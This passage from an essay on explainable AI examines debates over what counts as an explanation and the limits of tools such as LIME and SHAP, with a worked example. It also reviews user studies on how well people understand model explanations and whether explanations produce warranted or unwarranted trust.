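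Páez's pragmatic account, which tolerates openly simplified models, gives more weight to the first requirement. Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) takes a similar position on science, requiring truth within limits that the researcher states and tests. Oh points out that people rely on human experts whose accounts of their own reasoning are often reconstructions. But an expert's good record, though a reason to trust her judgements, is no reason to believe her account of how she reached them.

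Pragmatic theories can rely too much on context. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that an early one, by Bas van Fraassen, let context decide almost freely what counts as an admissible answer. Räz responds that context determines the question but not which facts answer it. If the applicant asks what small change would have got her the loan, only facts about the model's boundary between approval and refusal can answer her question.

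Räz requires that an explanation be understandable in principle, perhaps after scientific training or with guidance, whereas Sokol and Flach require that a selected group of people actually understand it. They could defend this stricter demand (this too is an inference) by saying that the applicant won't take a course in machine learning, so an explanation she could understand only after taking one wouldn't help her.

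This dispute is partly about the word "explanation", since what Hempel's theory would count as an explanation is roughly what Sokol and Flach call transparency. The definition can matter when a law entitles a bank's customer to an explanation. A bank that sends her a decision tree with 1,024 leaves has complied by Hempel's definition but not by Sokol and Flach's.

### Why no post-hoc tool suits every model

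Sokol and Flach also object to locating the quality of an explanation in the method. Tools such as LIME and SHAP work with any model, and their users may assume that they work equally well with every model. Sokol and Flach disagree, citing the "no free lunch" principle from computer science, which holds that no single algorithm outperforms all the others on every problem. They extend this principle to explanation tools by analogy, without proof.

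Sokol and Flach also make the more practical point that these tools hide choices. A surrogate explainer has to describe the case in terms a person can read, generate similar cases, and fit a simple model to the black box's outputs. Each step can be done in several ways, and the right one depends on the model and the data, but most tools come as finished products with only a few settings exposed. Sokol and Flach think that building a trustworthy post-hoc explainer may take as much work as building an interpretable model. They don't say which is better in general, since some organisations are stuck with old systems that they can only explain after the fact.

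They also warn that some tools' guarantees hold only under narrow assumptions, such as that the black box is a linear model. Günther and colleagues have since made this more precise. LIME recovers the weights of a linear function, and SHAP recovers those of a linear or additive one, but such functions hardly need a separate explanation. SHAP values are informative, in their sense, for decision trees of small depth but not for trees of unrestricted size. An explanation can also become informative if the developer vouches that it holds throughout a neighbourhood of similar cases.

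A simple calculation illustrates how much a hidden choice can matter. Let the black box be the function f(x) = x³, and suppose a tool explains its behaviour at x = 1 by fitting a straight line. The tool samples points evenly within a distance h of 1 and finds the line with the smallest squared error. (LIME also gives nearby points more weight, which this example leaves out.) Write each point as 1 + u, where u runs from −h to h. Then

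(1 + u)³ = 1 + 3u + 3u² + u³.

The slope of the best line is the average of u(1 + u)³ divided by the average of u². The odd powers of u average to zero, while u² averages to h²/3 and u⁴ to h⁴/5. The slope is therefore

(h² + h⁴/5) ÷ (h²/3) = 3 + 3h²/5.

With h = 0.1 the slope is 3.006, very close to the curve's true slope of 3 at that point. With h = 2 it is 5.4. The line's height at x = 1 also changes with h. It is 1 + h², which is 1.01 for the narrow sample and 5 for the wide one, although f(1) is 1. Each line is the best fit over its own range, but someone given only the slope of 5.4 would get a poor idea of how the function behaves near x = 1.

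The slope depends on the method's settings, not on the explainee. A mathematician and a schoolchild who use the same h will get the same slope, whatever their background knowledge. The example therefore supports Sokol and Flach's case against universal tools, but not their claim that explainability depends on the recipient.

Rudin, Haufe and Sokol could all agree on these numbers and on the need to tell the reader what h was. They could also agree that a false explanation is bad and that understanding is worth having. Sokol and Flach differ from a theory like Hempel's in treating understanding as part of what makes something an explanation, rather than as a further effect that a good explanation may fail to have.

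## Testing explanations on people: understanding, error and trust

If understanding is part of what makes something an explanation, someone has to check whether the recipient has understood. Sokol and Flach recommend experiments with people in the real-life setting where the system will operate. They want these experiments to test more than whether participants can complete a task, because the man in the Chinese Room completes his task perfectly without understanding Chinese. When they revised the preprint in 2022, they knew of only a few relevant experiments and relied mainly on two.

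### Predicting what a model will do

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, asked whether simple models are easier to understand than black boxes. They ran two online surveys in the United States with 168 participants each. Participants in one survey worked in schools and saw models that predict which pupils will fail. Participants in the other worked in the property business and saw models that predict whether a house will sell for at least $645,000.

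Each participant worked with one black box and one simple model. The black box was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The simple model was either a single decision tree, shown as a diagram, or a linear regression, shown as a formula. Everyone saw a ranking of the features by overall importance, and some participants also saw SHAP scores for the random forest. For each model, participants predicted its output for one pupil or house. They then saw its output for another and named the feature that had the most influence on the model's output overall.

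On average, people did no better with simple models than with black boxes on either task. In the schools survey, the best predictions came from participants who had the black box without SHAP scores, and so had the least information. Participants in both surveys also found the simple models more confusing.

Participants gave their worst answers about feature importance with the decision tree. Many chose the feature at the top of the diagram or one at the bottom, although they had received a ranking that showed otherwise. The feature at the top of a tree may not be the most important. For example, a bank's tree might first split applicants by whether they are self-employed, then require savings of £20,000 from the self-employed and £5,000 from everyone else. Self-employment would affect the outcome only for applicants with savings between those two figures, and savings alone would decide the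 rest.

Bell and colleagues admit that their question about importance was confusing. It showed participants one pupil but asked about the whole model, so some answered about the pupil. The prediction task was also a weak test, since each participant made only one prediction per model and a guess between two outcomes is often right.

A good score on that task would not satisfy Sokol and Flach. Bell and colleagues compare their participants to people who can use a television without knowing how it produces a picture. Sokol and Flach call this kind of knowledge a functional model, and they want explanations to give people more. The surveys therefore show that a black box can be as predictable to its users as a simple model, but not that people understand it equally well.

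In the other experiment, *I Don't Get It, but It Seems Valid!* (2021), Herm, Wanner and colleagues asked 165 participants how explainable they found several models, including one with an added post-hoc explanation. They also tested, in three scenarios with different stakes, whether participants had retained the information and could apply it to new problems. The model with the added explanation did well on both comprehensibility and problem-solving. Sokol and Flach note that this result fits poorly with Rudin's case for simple models, but that such explanations may still misrepresent the model.

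Ratings of perceived explainability are an unreliable substitute for comprehension tests, because the two don't reliably correlate. Herm (2023), *Algorithmic Decision-Making Facilities*, a dissertation that includes this experiment, describes the correlation as "almost significant (with outliers)" in its English abstract and as mostly significant in its German one.

Another experiment in the dissertation shows how a rating can go wrong. Medical students rated explanations of models that detect heart disease or brain tumours, on a scale from 1 to 7. For heart disease, the median rating was 6 for a single decision tree and 5 for a random forest of 100 trees, and the difference was not significant. Herm suggests that the students may have rated the forest highly because they never saw all its trees, so most of its complexity was hidden.

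### What a true explanation leaves open

In *Helpful, Misleading or Confusing* (Small, Xuan et al., 2023), Sokol and three colleagues at RMIT University proposed a more careful way to test people. They plan to measure comprehension, confidence and contentment. Comprehension includes knowing both what an explanation tells you and what it doesn't. Confidence is how sure the explainee is of her own understanding, and contentment is how reliable and informative she finds the explanation. The paper reports no results.

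A larger team, again including Sokol, then ran such a study, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024), with 200 people in the United Kingdom recruited through a crowdsourcing site. The researchers trained two transparent models on medical records to sort people into high and low risk of disease. About half the participants worked with a decision tree and the rest with a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much as a linear model does and turns the total into a probability.

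Each participant saw four explanations:

- The model architecture was the tree diagram itself, or the equation with a table of its weights.
- The decision surface was a chart of how one person's prediction would change if two features varied and the rest stayed fixed.
- The feature importance chart had a bar for each feature and covered the model as a whole.
- The counterfactual was a sentence about one person's prediction.

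All four explanations were true to the model, so the researchers could rule out low fidelity as a cause of mistakes. They presented each explanation as if it concerned a different disease and patient, to stop participants from carrying over what they had learned.

Participants then judged two statements about each explanation as true, false or impossible to infer from it. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, a counterfactual might give lower values of glucose and body mass index that would together have put the patient at low risk. This doesn't show that these two features matter most to her result, because the counterfactual gives no information about the other five. Similarly, the importance chart shows that a feature matters a lot but not whether a higher value raises or lowers the risk.

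| Explanation | Correct on what it settled | Correct on what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% |

Xuan and colleagues report the 39% and the percentages in the middle column. The other three percentages are estimates from their regression, whose coefficients are differences in log-odds. For counterfactuals, the odds of a correct answer are 0.39 ÷ 0.61 = 0.64. The coefficient of 0.53 means these odds are e^0.53 = 1.7 times the odds for model architecture, which are therefore about 0.38, a 27% chance. The same method reproduces the middle column to within a percentage point.

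These scores are low. Guessing between "true" and "false" at random would match the 50% for model architecture. On the open statements, only the counterfactuals beat the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three answers. Participants chose "cannot infer" for an average of 1.875 of the eight questions. Combined with the estimates above, this implies that they chose it for about 28% of the open statements and 19% of the settled ones, so they could barely tell the two apart.

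### Are clear explanations more misleading?

Xuan and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion, that the explanations people understand best are also the ones they most often misread. Their statistics support only part of this. In the regression for the open statements, only counterfactuals differ significantly from model architecture, and pairwise tests confirm that participants did better with counterfactuals than with each of the other three explanations. But participants did not do significantly worse with feature importance or decision surfaces, the two clearest explanations, than with model architecture, the least clear.

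The pattern doesn't hold among individuals either. Participants who understood more of what the explanations settled did not do significantly better or worse on what the explanations left open. The best evidence for the claim is the contrast between decision surfaces and counterfactuals. In the decision-tree version, the statement that the explanations left open was worded identically for both, and people made more mistakes with the clearer explanation.

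Even that contrast may have another cause. Small and colleagues had planned to offer "can't say" and "don't know" as separate answers. Xuan and colleagues offered only "cannot infer", so a participant who was confused by a counterfactual could choose it and get the open statement right. They checked whether unsure participants did this, and those with low confidence chose "cannot infer" 1.95 times, barely more than average. That counts against this explanation of the contrast, but the check compares participants rather than types of explanation, so it doesn't rule out that confusion about counterfactuals played a part.

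The confidence results are a bigger problem for relying on explainees' own judgement. Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, averaging 72 on settled statements and 67 on open ones. On settled statements, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong, for all four explanations. On open statements, people who had read too much into an explanation were more confident than those who had not. This difference was significant for feature importance and model architecture but not for the other two explanations.

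The same problem affected ratings of how easy an explanation was to understand. Participants rated decision surfaces highest and model architecture lowest, in line with their scores on the settled statements. A designer who looked only at those ratings and scores would choose the decision surface without learning that about three quarters of its readers drew a conclusion it didn't support.

### Did background knowledge matter?

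The study also offers a check on the preprint's formula, in which explainability depends on what the explainee already knows. People with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics got an average of 2.74 of the four settled statements right, against 2.46 for the others. Participants with more education did better on both kinds of statement. But those who scored higher on a test of reading graphs did slightly worse on the settled statements, the opposite of what one would expect from the formula.

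The gap of 0.28 between the two groups is about 7 percentage points, compared with 35 points between the clearest and the least clear explanation. In this study, the form of the explanation made far more difference than the reader's technical background. This need not contradict Sokol and Flach, because 79% of the participants had little or no knowledge of machine learning. A sample that included engineers might have shown a much larger effect of background knowledge.

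The sample suits the case of the refused applicant, who is probably a layperson too, but it is a poor guide to what doctors, developers or regulators would make of the same charts. The participants were also reading about imaginary patients, and nothing happened to them if they were wrong, so the study did not follow Sokol and Flach's recommendation to test people in the setting where they will use the system. Bell and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their study, in which the teachers had no real pupils at stake.

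### Correct and effective

The confident participants who misread the importance chart felt that they understood it. If that feeling were the measure of an explanation, the chart would have succeeded with them. Xuan and colleagues could identify their mistakes only because they knew what the chart showed and what it left out. Even if understanding is in the mind of the beholder, someone has to check it against the model.

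It is less clear what the designer should do about such mistakes. The designer could add a warning under the chart that the bars do not show direction. Xuan and colleagues doubt that warnings are enough, because any explanation leaves out far more than a designer could list. They suggest pairing explanations that fill each other's gaps, such as a counterfactual with an importance chart, so that readers can look up which features matter most. They did not test whether this works.

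In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) separate the technical correctness of an explanation from its social effectiveness. An algorithmic test can establish whether the information is true of the model, and experiments with people can then establish whether the way a tool presents it helps them. A correct explanation is wasted effort if it is ineffective, but an incorrect one that is effective is dangerous because people will believe it.

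Sokol and Vogt model their procedure on software testing, where engineers check each part of a program alone, then groups of parts, then the whole program, and finally whether it meets its users' needs. With LIME, a bank might first check that the tool generates realistic applicants to compare with the real one. It would then check that the simple model fitted to them agrees with the black box, and only then show the chart to customers. If customers drew the wrong conclusions, the bank would know that the fault lay in the chart or in how they read it, and not in the simple model, which it could not know from testing only the finished tool.

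Sokol and Vogt also use the separation to reduce the number of expensive experiments with people. They say a new algorithm for producing counterfactuals needs only technical tests, since researchers have already tested counterfactuals thoroughly on people. This conflicts with their warning in the same paper that results from one setting often fail to carry over to another. It is also hard to reconcile with the study Sokol had just co-written, in which participants scored 53% on counterfactuals. A bank that followed the advice would know that its counterfactuals were true but not whether its customers could use them.

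This separation of correctness from effectiveness refines the preprint's definition of explainability and qualifies its advice on testing. Sokol and Vogt still describe explainability as a process between an explainer and an explainee, rather than a property of a chart or a sentence. But Sokol and Flach had favoured understanding over other measures for judging explanation methods. Sokol and Vogt use at least two criteria, and an explanation can fail the technical one before anybody has read it. The change is smaller than it may look, because the preprint already described low fidelity as a serious fault, although it did not include fidelity in the evaluation.

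They add a check on the model itself. An explanation can accurately describe a model that is wrong about the world, and the explainee may then have good reason to reject it. She may also reject a correct explanation of a good model because her beliefs are mistaken. Her reaction looks the same in both cases, so an experimenter can't tell them apart without testing the model separately.

According to *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023), the level of understanding to aim for depends on the explainer's goal and the situation, so tests should not all require the same level.

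### Trust and empty reasons

People may accept an explanation without understanding anything. Sokol's preprint with Flach and his paper with Vogt both cite a well-known experiment that the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues published in 1978. A researcher approached people at a university photocopier and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, some were also given a real reason, that the researcher was in a rush, and others were told "because I have to make copies", which applies to anyone using a photocopier.

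When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if given no reason, 94% if given the real reason, and 93% if given the empty one. With 20 pages, 24% agreed if given either no reason or the empty one, and 42% if given the real one.

Langer and her colleagues measured whether people gave way, which somebody can do out of politeness without believing that they have learned anything. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that an explanation can make people falsely believe they understand a system, which is what Sokol and Vogt cite it for. The result for 20 pages also suggests that people pay more attention to a reason when agreeing would inconvenience them. A refused loan matters a good deal to the applicant, so she may be harder to satisfy than somebody waiting at a photocopier.

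The experiment is still a good reason not to judge an explanation by the trust it produces. Small and colleagues distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust. A doctor's trust in a model is warranted if it depends on the model being reliable, and unwarranted if she would trust the model just as much when it was wrong, perhaps because every prediction comes with a neat chart. More trust therefore doesn't show that an explanation is better, and a good explanation of a bad model should reduce trust.

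Neither Bell and colleagues nor Xuan and colleagues measured trust in the model. The confidence scores in the later study measure how much people trusted their own understanding, and a doctor who is certain she has understood a model can refuse to use it for that reason. To tell warranted trust from unwarranted, an experimenter would have to vary the model's quality while keeping the style of explanation the same, and see whether people's trust rose and fell with that quality.
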